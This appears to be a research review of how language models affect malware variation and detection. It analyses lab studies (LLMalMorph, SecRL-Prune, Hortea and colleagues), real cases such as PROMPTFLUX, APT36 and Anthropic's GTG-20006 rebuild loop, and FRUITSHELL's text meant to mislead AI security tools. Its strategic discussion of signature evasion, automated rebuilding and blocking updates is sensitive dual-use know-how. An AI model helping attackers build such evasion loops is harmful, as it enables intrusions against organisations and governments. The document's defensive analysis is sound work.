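Difficult techniques have usually spread among criminals after somebody packaged them for others to use. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes how this happened with Zeus, a program for stealing bank details that appeared in 2007. It originally cost several thousand dollars a copy, and buyers had to adapt it to each bank and find their own way to spread it. After somebody leaked the source code, the market for the program itself disappeared, and members of the Zeus community began charging customers a monthly fee to configure and maintain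 it.

Booters, which are services that flood a website or a rival gamer's connection with traffic until it fails, developed in a similar way. Attackers once needed their own botnet to do this, but now they only need to pay a booter. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring* reports that such services have reduced the skill barrier to "near zero".

Packaging a technique as a ready-made tool does not guarantee wide use. Few virus writers adopted Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine. They still had to write the virus themselves, and antivirus companies could study the engine. A service that does more of the work and whose methods stay private should spread more easily.

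People have already packaged some AI attack tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that anyone can download software that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack, and that the software's approach is similar to one the company saw in a suspected state-sponsored campaign in 2025.

The prediction would be wrong if many unskilled attackers got working, undetected variants by asking a general-purpose model directly, without a purpose-built kit or service. This may be hard to judge, because a chatbot is itself a service that anyone can rent. Hughes and colleagues found that when forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a human, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own agents. No separate market for such bots developed. A shortage of criminal AI kits is therefore only weak evidence that criminals are not using AI.

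### Attackers who face behavioural detection will gain more from avoiding malware than from more variants

The timing example also shows why better disguise may help an attacker less than avoiding behavioural checks. If an attacker's files escape recognition 25 per cent of the time, perfect disguise can multiply successful attacks by at most four. If a behavioural check stops 95 per cent of runs, avoiding it could multiply them by up to twenty. An attacker who already rebuilds within an hour can gain only another 4 per cent from better disguise. The factor of twenty is an upper limit, since defenders also look for suspicious logins and it takes time or money to get stolen passwords.

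Attackers can combine malware with legitimate logins. Those who used Dridex infected computers with it, then logged in with the passwords it stole. Verizon found malware in 90 per cent of its 2015 espionage incidents, although fewer organisations had EDR then. More recently, Anthropic reported that an espionage group had automated the rebuilding of its malware but got in mainly by abusing the legitimate sign-in process of cloud email services.

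The prediction would be weaker if attackers who bought more variants completed more attacks for the same money than attackers who switched to stolen passwords or legitimate tools, when both groups faced equally good behavioural detection. A continued rise in malware-free attacks alone would not confirm the prediction, because companies' move to online services could also explain it.

### Which stage is the bottleneck

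The effect of cheaper variants depends on what else limits attackers. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that the main danger of advanced AI is that it could drastically reduce the cost of attack stages that used to be expensive, slow or demanding. It proposes tracking this as economists track inflation, by measuring changes in the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks.

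Finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, so AI could save an attacker a lot, whereas crypting services already sold new malware variants for a few dollars. But Rodriguez and colleagues also cite AI progress in polymorphism and evasion as a reason to include malware in their basket. This makes sense if dependable evasion is the expensive part, and some attackers were paying private developers thousands of dollars a month for it. In another invented example, a campaign costs $10,000 a month, half of which pays such a developer. If a model did the job equally well for $500, the cost would fall by 45 per cent. A model that only produced different-looking files would save this attacker very little.

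Much of the other work in cybercrime is dull. Collier and colleagues interviewed eleven people who ran booters and searched posts on cybercrime forums. The interviewees spent most of their time on support and maintenance, such as configuring servers, finding new hosting companies after a ban and dealing with customers' problems. Somebody else wrote in a chat channel about deleting a whole botnet out of boredom. One provider said that creating a booter was easy but that supplying the attack capacity was "the tricky part". The largest booters rented dozens of servers, but few competent people were willing to manage them. When such a person left, the service could quickly lose its reputation and customers.

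New variants would have solved few of these problems. Botnet operators need undetected malware to replace the machines they lose, but they also need to spread it and keep their servers running. Hughes and colleagues concluded that coding "was not a rate limiting step" for the criminals they studied, who could reuse existing scripts. In 2026, forum members often announced that they had finished a program with AI's help and then complained that they could not make money from it.

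*Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, treats cybercrime as entrepreneurship and distinguishes the barriers to starting a criminal operation from the factors that stop it growing. Easily produced malware variants could help more people start operations without helping many of them expand.

This evidence applies best to ordinary, high-volume crime. Booters do not have to hide a file on the victim's computer, and open forums reveal little about closed criminal groups or intelligence agencies. Detection might well be the main obstacle for a well-staffed espionage group that wants to stay inside one ministry's network for months.

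AI could also make cheaper variation matter more by reducing a campaign's other costs. Collier and colleagues found that booter operators and similar groups had generally not automated their maintenance work because they lacked the skill. Hughes and colleagues report that by 2026 the agents forum members discussed were mostly doing dull administrative tasks of this kind. If agents cut the other costs of the invented $2,000 campaign from $1,800 to $200, while its ten rebuilds still cost $200, rebuilds would make up half the total. Cutting their price to $1 each would then save 47.5 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent.

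### Where the analogy could break

Mutation engines were designed to change a program's form without changing its function. A language model may be able to write a program that reaches the same goal by different steps, which Kolbitsch and colleagues had considered hard to automate. If a model could do this reliably, behaviour might not stay useful for detection much longer than shared code does. In the timing example, if a variant's new behaviour let 20 per cent of runs past the check instead of 5 per cent, the faster attacker's effective share would rise from 4.8 to 19.2 per cent. Attackers still can't change everything. Ransomware, for instance, must somehow make the victim's files unusable.

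Language models can also vary parts of an attack that mutation engines left unchanged. Hughes and colleagues note that defenders recognise mass phishing emails and fraudulent websites by their repeated patterns, and that AI-generated text makes this method less effective.

An AI agent may be able to run the whole rebuild loop, including the steps that a crypting service left to its customers. They had to notice that defenders had detected a file, order a replacement and put it into use. Anthropic has reported one group that automated these steps, and argues that such attackers could, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders can develop them. Automation matters most when rebuilds usually fail. If each attempt takes six minutes and nine in ten still contain a feature that defenders recognise, the attacker needs an hour on average to get a usable variant. With a detection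 lag of 24 hours, the attacker again goes undetected 96 per cent of the time.

Defenders can use the same models to analyse samples, write signatures and investigate alarms. This could shorten only the part of the detection lag that comes after somebody notices the malware. Maltese Amoeba had probably spread unnoticed for months, and faster analysis would have saved less than two days.

Nobody could withdraw access to the Mutation Engine once Dark Avenger had released it. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can look for misuse and close accounts, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that police could use chatbots to monitor criminals. Neither is possible when attackers download a model and run it themselves. Defenders can download the same model and study its output, but it may not leave traces as consistent as those that made the Mutation Engine detectable.

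## Laboratory tests of malware variants written by language models

Researchers began testing in early 2023 whether language models could supply attackers with new malware variants. The first tests each demonstrated a single program. Since then, researchers have generated hundreds of variants, measured how much they differ and, in some cases, checked that they still work.

### The chatbot demonstrations of 2023

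In January 2023, Goldman's *ChatGPT's Dark Side* reported a warning from two researchers at the security company CyberArk that attackers could use ChatGPT to create polymorphic malware. HITB's *ChatGPT* (2023), the abstract of a CyberArk conference talk that April, claims that ChatGPT eliminates the high cost of developing such malware, but it gives no measurements.

The malware analyst Marcus Hutchins called CyberArk's claims "either misleading or false" in *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (MalwareTech, 2023). He found that the company's published example did not work. He also argued that security products no longer rely on signatures alone, and that criminals could already buy much better disguises from crypting services.

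In March 2023 the security company HYAS presented BlackMamba, a program that records what a user types, using code that a language model writes anew each time the program runs. According to Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023), HYAS tested it against one endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, which it called "industry leading" but did not name. The product often raised no alerts, and HYAS concluded that such malware was "virtually undetectable". SentinelOne, a competitor, then built an imitation of BlackMamba and showed its own product detecting and stopping it. The company argued in *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware* (2023) that defenders had long known about both polymorphism and malware that stays in memory.

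These two tests do not contradict each other, because each tried one program against one product. Field Effect's *The brass tacks of AI and cybersecurity*, a commentary from another security company, notes that HYAS did not give the product's settings or say whether it was up to date. Field Effect also asked whether HYAS had tried the original, hand-written version of the program on the same product. If the product missed that version too, the AI-generated code made no difference.

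Early academic tests produced more variants, with mixed results in evading antivirus engines. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), a survey, describes a study that made 4,820 working variants with GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Most engines missed some of them, but detection rates varied widely. *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2024), another survey, reports that the researcher Botacin found that every engine recognised some model-made versions and none recognised certain others.

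### Measuring the variety in 200 programs

In *The Infinite Mutation Engine*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) measured how much the variants differ from one another. They had Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, repeatedly write a small program that finds certain files, encrypts them and sends them to a server. Each program had four parts, one for each task and one to run the other three in order. Another copy of the model wrote tests for the first three parts. The researchers' software then ran the finished program in an isolated environment and checked that the right files had arrived intact.

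The researchers collected 200 working programs. For half, they gave the model only a description of the task, and for the other half, they also asked it to make each version different from the earlier ones.

They compared the programs on two measures, structural distance and semantic distance, and zero means no difference on either. Structural distance represents each program as a tree, in which each instruction branches into the smaller pieces that make it up. It is the smallest number of pieces that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one tree into the other, divided by the number of pieces in the larger tree. If the larger tree has 500 pieces and the conversion takes 190 changes, the distance is 0.38. Semantic distance is meant to show whether two programs do similar things. A separate model, trained on code, turns each program into a long list of numbers, and similar programs should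 get similar lists.

The researchers also ran a clustering program, which finds dense groups of similar items and leaves out any item without enough close neighbours. Defenders use such methods to sort new files into families. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for programs written without a request for variety and the second is for programs written with one.

| Part of the program | Average structural distance | Average semantic distance | Share left unclustered by structure |
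|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35, 0.38 | 0.07, 0.08 | 91%, 93% |
| Encrypting them | 0.38, 0.43 | 0.12, 0.11 | not given, 88% |
| Sending them | 0.24, 0.26 | 0.17, 0.10 | 81%, 2% |
| Running the other parts | 0.09, 0.38 | 0.03, 0.14 | 0%, 90% |

When the researchers asked for variety, 88 to 93 per cent of the programs fell into no cluster in three of the four parts, though the model had already produced much of this variety without being asked. The request made the most difference to the part that runs the others, which the model otherwise wrote almost the same way every time.

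The unclustered share is an unreliable measure of variety because the researchers set the distance within which programs counted as "close" separately for each set, choosing whichever value gave the clearest groups. For the part that sends files, the share fell from 81 to 2 per cent when they asked for variety, even though the average structural distance rose slightly. The limit was 0.05 without that request and 0.35 with it. Hortea and colleagues attribute the fall to two families that formed because most of the versions written with the request used one of two network protocols, but the looser limit would have left far fewer programs unclustered in any case.

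The requested versions formed a single group by semantic distance in three of the four parts. The researchers see this as a risk, because a defender's model could not tell the versions apart. But the grouping could help a defender who only wants to recognise the family, provided that harmless programs fall outside the group. The researchers reported no comparison with harmless programs.

### How many signatures the programs required

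Despite this variety, which Hortea and colleagues call "wide but shallow", a few simple signatures matched all the programs. The researchers searched the code for shared sequences of one to ten words or symbols. For the part that sends files and the part that runs the others, one rule matched all 100 programs in each half of the experiment, at every sequence length. The parts that find and encrypt files each needed at most two rules when the researchers had asked for variety, and at most three when they had not. Since every complete program contains all four parts, one rule would be enough to flag all 100.

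As with the Mutation Engine, the varied programs shared some sequences, but here these came from the experiment's design. The researchers had specified how the four parts must connect, so every program contained the same names at those connections. They write that the model treats these connections as unchangeable, but they had told it to keep them. The test therefore shows that a constant feature remains useful to defenders however much the surrounding code varies, but not how often model-written malware has such a feature.

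Hortea and colleagues also scored their rules on the same programs they had used to find them. This probably matters little, because a new program from the same experiment would have had the same connections. False alarms are a bigger uncertainty, because the researchers did not report testing the rules on harmless software, although they did exclude sequences made up entirely of the programming language's standard vocabulary.

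The study covered only static detection, and no antivirus product scanned the programs. All 200 programs still had to find, encrypt and send files, which is the kind of activity behavioural detection looks for. The results therefore measure novelty, not how long any program would have gone undetected on a protected computer.

### The price of a variant

Hortea and colleagues put the average cost of a working program at $0.41, or $0.73 when they asked the model for variety. The cost rose mainly because those requests were much longer. The model also failed slightly more often, but this raised the average only from 7.5 to 7.9 calls per program.

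Both figures assume a discount for text the model has already processed. At list price, the programs cost $0.44 and $1.16. The figures also leave out the calls in which the model wrote tests, which made up more than two-fifths of all calls. If a testing call cost as much as the average code-writing call, the discounted costs would be about $0.73 and $1.29.

Even these higher prices are low, but variants were already cheap. The crypting service that opened in 2022 charged about 60 cents per renewal on its monthly plan. That price included an effort to keep evading antivirus products, whereas the model wrote a simple new program that nobody had tested against any of them.

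The measured price also omits the labour of building and running the system, the cost of getting the program onto a victim's computer, and any testing against real defences. The experiment does not show whether a model could replace the private developers some attackers pay for reliable evasion.

An attacker who runs a model on their own computer pays no fee per request. Hortea and colleagues tested seven small models that can be run this way, with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They asked the models to write only the part of the malware that finds files. The five smallest models never produced a working version in 19,771 attempts. The largest succeeded in 126 of 2,480 attempts, or 5.1 per cent.

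Those 126 versions were more varied than Claude's by both measures of distance. The researchers attribute this to errors such as stray text and calls to functions that do not exist, although they had also counted these versions as working. If they are right about the errors, the worst code in the study received the highest novelty scores.

The experiment cannot support the researchers' conclusion that attackers still need the most advanced models. The largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, have hundreds of times as many parameters as the largest model tested. Other researchers had already obtained working variants from open-weight models of moderate size.

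### Rewriting existing malware

*LLMalMorph* (2025) tested an open-weight model of 22 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. The researchers used it to rewrite parts of the source code of ten Windows malware programs, including the ransomware Conti and Babuk. They produced 618 variants and submitted them to VirusTotal.

Fewer engines flagged the variant than the original in 449 cases, or 73 per cent. The drop was largest for a simple program called Exeinfector, whose average detection rate fell from 72 to 41 per cent. For four others, the average fell by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, to between 50 and 72 per cent. For several programs, including Conti, it hardly fell. The engines that still flagged a variant were probably recognising something other than an exact fingerprint, which fits the prediction that fingerprint matching is the first detection method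 to fail.

The researchers rewrote each program one function at a time and counted the result of every step as a variant. Many of the 618 variants therefore contain all the changes made to the previous one, so their successes and failures are not independent.

Many variants also no longer behaved like the original. The researchers ran them in a sandbox and counted a variant as working if it made at least 96 per cent of the original's system requests in the same order. Among the variants that fewer engines flagged, the share that passed ranged from 20 per cent for Conti to 86 per cent for RedPetya, which is also ransomware. For half of the ten programs, it was below 42 per cent. The variants that passed made nearly the same requests as the original, so a behaviour model like those of Kolbitsch and colleagues would have had much the same activity to recognise, though the researchers did not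 test this.

*LLMalMorph* is unusual in measuring human effort. An expert spent 13.67 hours repairing code that would not compile, or about 1.3 minutes per variant. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, that is 66 cents per variant, about as much as Hortea and colleagues' model calls. The cost per useful variant is higher, because these repairs did not restore lost functions. If half of the 449 less-detected variants worked, the repair time comes to about 3.7 minutes for each of those working variants.

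The researchers also report that up to 91 per cent of variants got past a machine-learning classifier. That was the highest rate among 24 combinations of program and rewriting method, and in 15 of them no variant got past. They had also tried two other classifiers, but neither detected any of the ten original programs, so those classifiers could not be used to test whether rewriting helped malware evade detection.

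### Newer tests with smaller models

Two studies from 2026 found large effects with models much smaller than LLMalMorph's. *SecRL-Prune* compressed two open-weight models of about seven billion parameters by 20 per cent and had each model rewrite one function in each of three malicious scripts. The number of VirusTotal engines that flagged the first script fell from 28 of 63 to 12 with one model and 9 with the other. For the second script, it fell from 25 to 7 and 6, and for the third, from 9 of 62 to 1 with both models. The study checked that all six variants still worked.

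Models of this size can therefore produce working variants, although rewriting one function in a short script is easier than writing a new program. Six variants are too few to estimate a success rate. The paper also reports only one scan of each file, so its results do not show how quickly the engines' detection improved.

VirusTotal counts also give every engine the same weight. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tested files from several tools that automatically alter malware to get past detectors. Most of the ten leading antivirus products resisted these files well, but some of VirusTotal's other engines missed many. A fall from 28 detections to 9 could therefore leave many users protected, or very few, depending on which 9 engines still detect the malware.

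*Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (Tran, Dahle and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier that sorts Android malware into families, using a map of which functions in a program call which others and a numerical description of each function. The classifier named the right family for 95 per cent of ordinary test samples. Among samples rewritten by a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, it named the right family for 48 per cent of those whose originals it had seen in training and 34 per cent of those whose originals it had not.

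Some of this weakness was unrelated to AI, because the classifier was only 58 per cent accurate on a separate set of less familiar malware. Naming the wrong malware family is also a less serious error than judging a program harmless. Tran and colleagues never compiled or ran the rewritten programs, so some of them may not have worked.

They then added variants written by a different model to the classifier's training data, which raised its accuracy to as much as 70 per cent on rewritten versions of familiar samples and 44 per cent on rewritten versions of unfamiliar ones. Making small random changes to the numerical descriptions, which requires no language model, worked about as well, with 72 and 43 per cent. Each figure comes from 100 samples and has a margin of error of about nine or ten points, so the improvement on unfamiliar samples could be partly chance. The larger improvement on familiar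 samples supports the prediction that detection recovers once defenders have samples to learn from, though the recovery was far from complete.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Effect on detection | Variants that worked | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMalMorph* | 618 variants of ten Windows programs | Fewer engines flagged 449 of them | 20 to 86% of the 449, depending on the program | 13.67 hours of repairs |
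| Hortea and colleagues | 200 versions of one new program | Not tested on antivirus products | All, because the researchers kept only working ones | Not reported |
| *SecRL-Prune* | Six variants of three scripts | 57 to 89% fewer engines flagged them | All | Not reported |
| Tran and colleagues | 200 rewritten Android samples | Accuracy of 48% and 34%, compared with 95% on ordinary samples | Not tested | Not reported |

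### Comparison with an existing tool

Of these four studies, only *LLMalMorph* compares the model with an existing tool for disguising malware, which is needed to judge uplift. The researchers ran MalGuise, which alters finished programs without using a language model, on four of their ten samples.

| Sample | Engines that flagged MalGuise's variant | Engines that flagged the language model's variants, on average |
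|---|---|---|
| Fungus | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Dexter | 78.2% | 72.2% |
| Conti | 66.7% | 63.7% |
| Babuk | 72.7% | 70.3% |

The language model did better on three of the four, but its average advantage was only about 2.4 percentage points. The comparison is rough because MalGuise produced one variant of each sample and was designed to evade a machine-learning classifier, not VirusTotal's engines. The language model's averages also include variants that no longer worked, and its method required the malware's source code and an expert's repairs. *SecRL-Prune* reports much larger falls in detection but gives no result for an ordinary crypter on the same three scripts.

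## Model-written malware in real attacks, 2025 and 2026

In a laboratory test, researchers know which programs a language model wrote because they asked it to write them. Investigators of a real attack usually have only the files on a victim's computer or an AI company's records of what an account requested, so they often have to infer whether a model wrote the code and whether using a model made any difference to the attack.

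### PROMPTFLUX and malware that calls a model

In early June 2025 Google discovered PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to have a language model keep rewriting it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) explains that the program requested new versions of its code from Gemini, Google's own model. One version of PROMPTFLUX was meant to replace all its code every hour, so each infected computer would have produced its own series of metamorphic variants. As with server-side polymorphism, an analyst would not have found the mutation engine in the file.

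PROMPTFLUX's author had disabled the function that would have replaced the program's code, and had limited how often it could contact Gemini. Google concluded that the program was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's computer. The case therefore does not show how many rewritten versions would have worked or escaped detection. Google inferred the author's goal from the disabled function and a likely profit motive from the file names, but it did not identify the author.

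PROMPTFLUX also depended on Google, which could cut it off. Google disabled the assets associated with the program and used what it learned to strengthen Gemini's refusals.

Google writes in its report that attackers are "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". It lists five such programs, three of which it had seen in real operations. By Google's descriptions, none of those three used a model to rewrite itself. FRUITSHELL carried text meant to mislead AI-based security products. QUIETVAULT stole developers' login tokens and used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. PROMPTSTEAL, which Google attributes to the Russian state-backed group APT28, queried an open-weight model for the commands it needed to collect documents from computers in Ukraine. The wording of those commands could change between runs, but the program still had to gather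 the documents and send them to the attackers.

Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported that the criminal market for AI tools had matured in 2025. On the forums it watched, sellers advertised almost every notable tool as helping with phishing, and some as generating malware. They priced the tools much like conventional ones, with free versions and subscriptions. This kind of packaging has usually come before wide use, but an advertisement does not show that a tool works or that many people have bought it.

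### Slopoly

IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a script that played at least some part in a real ransomware attack. Investigators found the script, which the researchers named Slopoly, in early 2026 on an infected server, where it let the attackers send commands to the machine. Comments in the code called it polymorphic, but it could not change its own code. The researchers believe that a separate builder program produced it and may give each copy different names and settings. Malware builders did this long before language models existed.

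The researchers called the script "mediocre at best" and inferred from its style that a language model had written it. It had extensive comments, careful error handling, clearly named variables and an unused function. A tidy human programmer might write code with some of the same features. The researchers could not tell which model the attackers had used.

Slopoly nevertheless helped the attackers keep access to the server for more than a week. The attack might have gone just as well without it, because they installed it late and had several other back doors. IBM X-Force could not recover any of the commands that the attackers sent through it, and suspects that they were testing it under real conditions.

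The group behind the attack, which IBM calls Hive0163, also had little need for a model to disguise its malware. It already used private crypters and had backdoors written in several programming languages. It got into the network by tricking somebody into running a malicious command. IBM thinks AI mainly saves such groups development time. That is plausible, but IBM did not measure how long Slopoly took to write or how long a human programmer would have needed.

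SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a smaller but similar case from June 2026. The security company Huntress recovered a script that an intruder had used to list a network's users and computers. The script's title included "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the intruder repeatedly asked a model for corrections. The script was a one-off, so no fingerprint of an earlier file could have matched it. It saved some work in the middle of the attack, but the intruder logged in with stolen credentials and took the data out with legitimate cloud tools, so neither step used malware.

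### APT36's daily variants

Of the groups in these reports, APT36, a Pakistan-based espionage group that mainly targets the Indian government and its embassies, comes closest to mass-producing malware. In *APT36*, a study for the security company Bitdefender, Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues found that the group had begun producing new malware variants every day. They attribute the campaign to APT36 with only medium confidence, but they consider the evidence of AI assistance conclusive. That evidence includes traces of AI code editors in the group's project files, which are stronger evidence than the style of the code alone.

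Customers of crypting services were already asking for daily builds, and Storm's operators had changed their file several times an hour, so a new file every day is not unusually fast. But APT36 was writing new programs instead of repacking old ones. It used several programming languages, some of them uncommon, apparently hoping that security products would be worse at detecting programs written in them. A model can translate a program into a language that its author has never learned, so this kind of variety had become much easier to produce.

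Many of the programs were faulty. One was supposed to steal passwords from web browsers but had a placeholder instead of the attackers' server address, so it could not send the passwords anywhere. Another reset its record of a computer's last contact whenever somebody checked that record, so the computer always appeared to be online. A count of new samples would have included the password stealer along with the programs that worked.

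Even so, the operators took screenshots, recorded audio and copied sensitive files to cloud storage. They began sending commands through two of the new programs on 8 December 2025 and were still doing so when Bitdefender published its study in March 2026. The model had sped up the production of malware, but the operators did the spying by hand, typing the commands themselves and making frequent mistakes.

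The group also put several programs on most victims' computers so that it could keep its access if security software blocked one. In an invented example where defenders have an 80 per cent chance of removing each program, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three programs survives is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single program. The real advantage is probably smaller, because defenders who find one malicious program are likely to search the computer for others, and there is no advantage if one behavioural rule catches all three.

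Schipor and colleagues are ambivalent about the strategy. They warn that a large volume of mediocre code can overwhelm defenders, but they also call APT36's change of approach a technical regression. They think it targets signatures, and that modern security products would still notice when one of the programs tampered with another program or contacted a cloud service. They do not report how many victims the group had before and after the change, which would be the most direct test of the strategy. APT36 apparently had doubts too, since it kept its older, established attack tools as a backup.

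The researchers also quote a recent finding by Google's threat analysts, who had "not yet observed" state-backed groups or propaganda operations achieving breakthrough capabilities with AI. APT36 fits that finding, although a group can do a lot of damage without a breakthrough.

### Unit 42's count of 405 samples

These cases don't show how common such malware is. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, searched for them in records from computers that run Palo Alto Networks' security software, and found 12 of them. The company says its products blocked all 12.

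Most of the other 393 appeared to be demonstrations by researchers, files that companies used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with the name of an AI product. Some of the demonstrations could attack only the computer they ran on or a private network. One ransomware program demanded payment to an address from which nobody could collect the money.

Even the 12 had very different connections to AI.

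| Malware | Files found | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, ransomware | 8 | Several researchers believe a model partly wrote it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe program | 1 | Posed as an AI application |
| Oyster, a back door | 1 | Hidden in a fake installer of a kind that Unit 42 says attackers now write with AI |
| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Arrived through a chain of infection that used AI |
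| A fake component of a Chinese security product | 1 | Attackers distributed it alongside AI-themed lures |

Unit 42 mentions seven FunkSec variants in its text but lists eight files, the number needed to reach 12. Their author compiled them within six days in January 2025, and Unit 42 takes this speed as a sign of AI assistance. It is weak evidence, since the makers of Securitysuite produced new files faster in 2010, though by repacking one program rather than revising it.

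Recipe Lister, the file that reached the most organisations, did not obviously benefit from model-written code. It appeared at more than 50 organisations and set off about 9,600 alerts. Static detection at first classified it as legitimate because it carried a valid digital signature. The security software later flagged it as suspicious because few programs at those organisations came from that signer and because its contents were heavily packed. A sandbox test then confirmed that it was malicious.

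Unit 42 concluded that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes", which fits the prediction that behaviour outlasts fingerprints. Unit 42's conclusion describes FunkSec well, but not programs such as PROMPTSTEAL, which query a model for instructions while running. PROMPTSTEAL still had to copy documents and send them out, though, so a defender could look for much the same activity.

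The figure of 12 in 405, or 3 per cent, is hard to interpret. Unit 42 searched for exact fingerprints, so it would have missed most altered copies, which are what easy variation should produce. Verizon had found only 0.5 per cent of ordinary malware fingerprints at more than one organisation, so 3 per cent is not obviously low. Unit 42 did not run the same search for 405 conventional samples as a comparison.

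The records from customers' computers also covered only December 2024 to June 2025. They ended more than a year before Unit 42 published the study, and before IBM found Slopoly or Bitdefender described APT36's new malware. Records covering a longer period would still not support the claim that about 97 per cent of the samples exist only in test environments and on VirusTotal, because a sample missing from one company's records could still have infected another company's customers.

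The perfect blocking record has a similar limitation. A security company can count only malware that somebody has recognised, so a program that everyone missed could not be on the list of 405. The sample of 12 files is also small. If they were random and independent, blocking all of them would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Eight of the files belong to one family, so it may be fairer to count five families, which raises the limit to 45 per cent.

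SecurityWeek's headline, *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, goes beyond what Unit 42's study measured. Unit 42 did not time any programmers or compare the success of model-written malware with that of hand-written malware.

Models may write a large share of malware. Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026) reported in August that, according to experts at the antivirus company Kaspersky, language models were generating substantial portions of malicious software. This does not contradict Unit 42. If malware authors adopt AI tools as other programmers have, most new malware could soon contain model-written code even if the number of successful attacks doesn't change.

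### GTG-20006 and its rebuild loop

The strongest evidence that AI can help attackers keep their malware undetected came from Anthropic in September 2026. The company reported that an espionage actor it calls GTG-20006, which it considers Russian, used its model Claude in operations or planning against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic says its evidence fits public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

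GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. If any did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, and the actor then used the new version in its operations. People mainly stepped in to adjust the agents' instructions. The agents took over much of the work that crypting services had left to their customers.

Anthropic argued that this had "inverted the cost back onto defenders", because a new signature no longer slowed down a capable attacker. It qualified the claim with "at least in theory", and elsewhere in the report limited it to defenders who rely on static detection alone.

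Anthropic's records are good evidence that the loop existed and that the actor used Claude to modify and redeploy detected malware, but much weaker evidence of how well the loop worked. Anthropic does not say how many times the agents rebuilt anything, how long a rebuild took, how often it failed or how long a new version survived on victims' computers. Without the rebuild time and the detection lag, nobody can calculate how much of the time the actor had working malware. Behavioural detection may also catch a program on a victim's computer even if the program passed a check before release.

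The actor designed some of its malware to stop security updates on victims' computers so that they would not receive new signatures, which suggests that new signatures still mattered. It would have had less reason to do this if rebuilding the malware had solved the problem. Rebuilding probably protected the file sent to the next victim, while blocking updates protected the copy already running on the last victim's computer. In the timing model, the first shortens rebuild time and the second lengthens detection lag. Blocking updates also gives defenders a new warning sign, since an organisation can check which of its computers have stopped receiving them.

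Much of the actor's success did not depend on malware. It took mail from at least eight organisations by abusing the sign-in process of cloud email services. It also used stolen credentials to enter a North African government agency, where it copied more than 300,000 national identity records. Anthropic does not say how much of the stolen data came from computers infected by the rebuilt malware, so the loop may have contributed nothing to the largest thefts, even if it was essential against some targets.

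The report also does not establish uplift, because Anthropic had no similar group working without AI to compare the attackers with. The company argues that even a year earlier such a campaign would have required many skilled operators. A Russian intelligence service presumably employs many, so the model may have saved it labour without giving it a new ability. The same saving could matter far more to a small criminal group.

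Anthropic notes that Microsoft published its own report in July on how the actor stole data and delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi networks. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of how the malware reached victims, but not the claim about rebuilding it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* publicised the loop, but its description comes from Anthropic's report.

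Unit 42's and Anthropic's findings can both be true because they cover different periods and draw on different evidence. Unit 42 looked for known files in records that ended in June 2025, while Anthropic described operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A security company sees what happens on its customers' computers but misses malware it does not recognise. An AI company can see an attacker at work before any victim notices, but only through accounts that use its models, and it often cannot tell what happened to the victim. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were the most notable and novel, so they show what a capable attacker can do rather than what most attackers do.

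Another case in the same report involved almost no disguise. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters group breached a software supplier and copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which let a program into an account without a password. The tokens covered more than 40 companies. AI agents did nearly all the work of the theft, which took about 34 hours. In another intrusion, the group used a single stolen token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Better malware variants would have added little to either attack.

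### What 832 banned accounts asked for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a broader study by Anthropic staff, avoids some of the problems of choosing notable cases. It analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

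| What the account used the model for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences in any way | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others on a victim's network | 6.5% |

Demand for disguise was high, perhaps because detection was a serious obstacle for these attackers, or perhaps only because disguising a file is an easy job to hand to a model. The figures show what people used the model for, but not whether the resulting malware evaded detection. Attackers might have done just as well buying the same service from a crypter seller.

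The accounts are also not a random sample of attackers. Guru and colleagues chose them from a larger number of banned accounts because their records contained enough detail to classify. The sample leaves out attackers whom Anthropic did not catch and those who ran a model on their own computers. The low figure for moving through a network may partly reflect that Anthropic banned some accounts before their attacks got that far.

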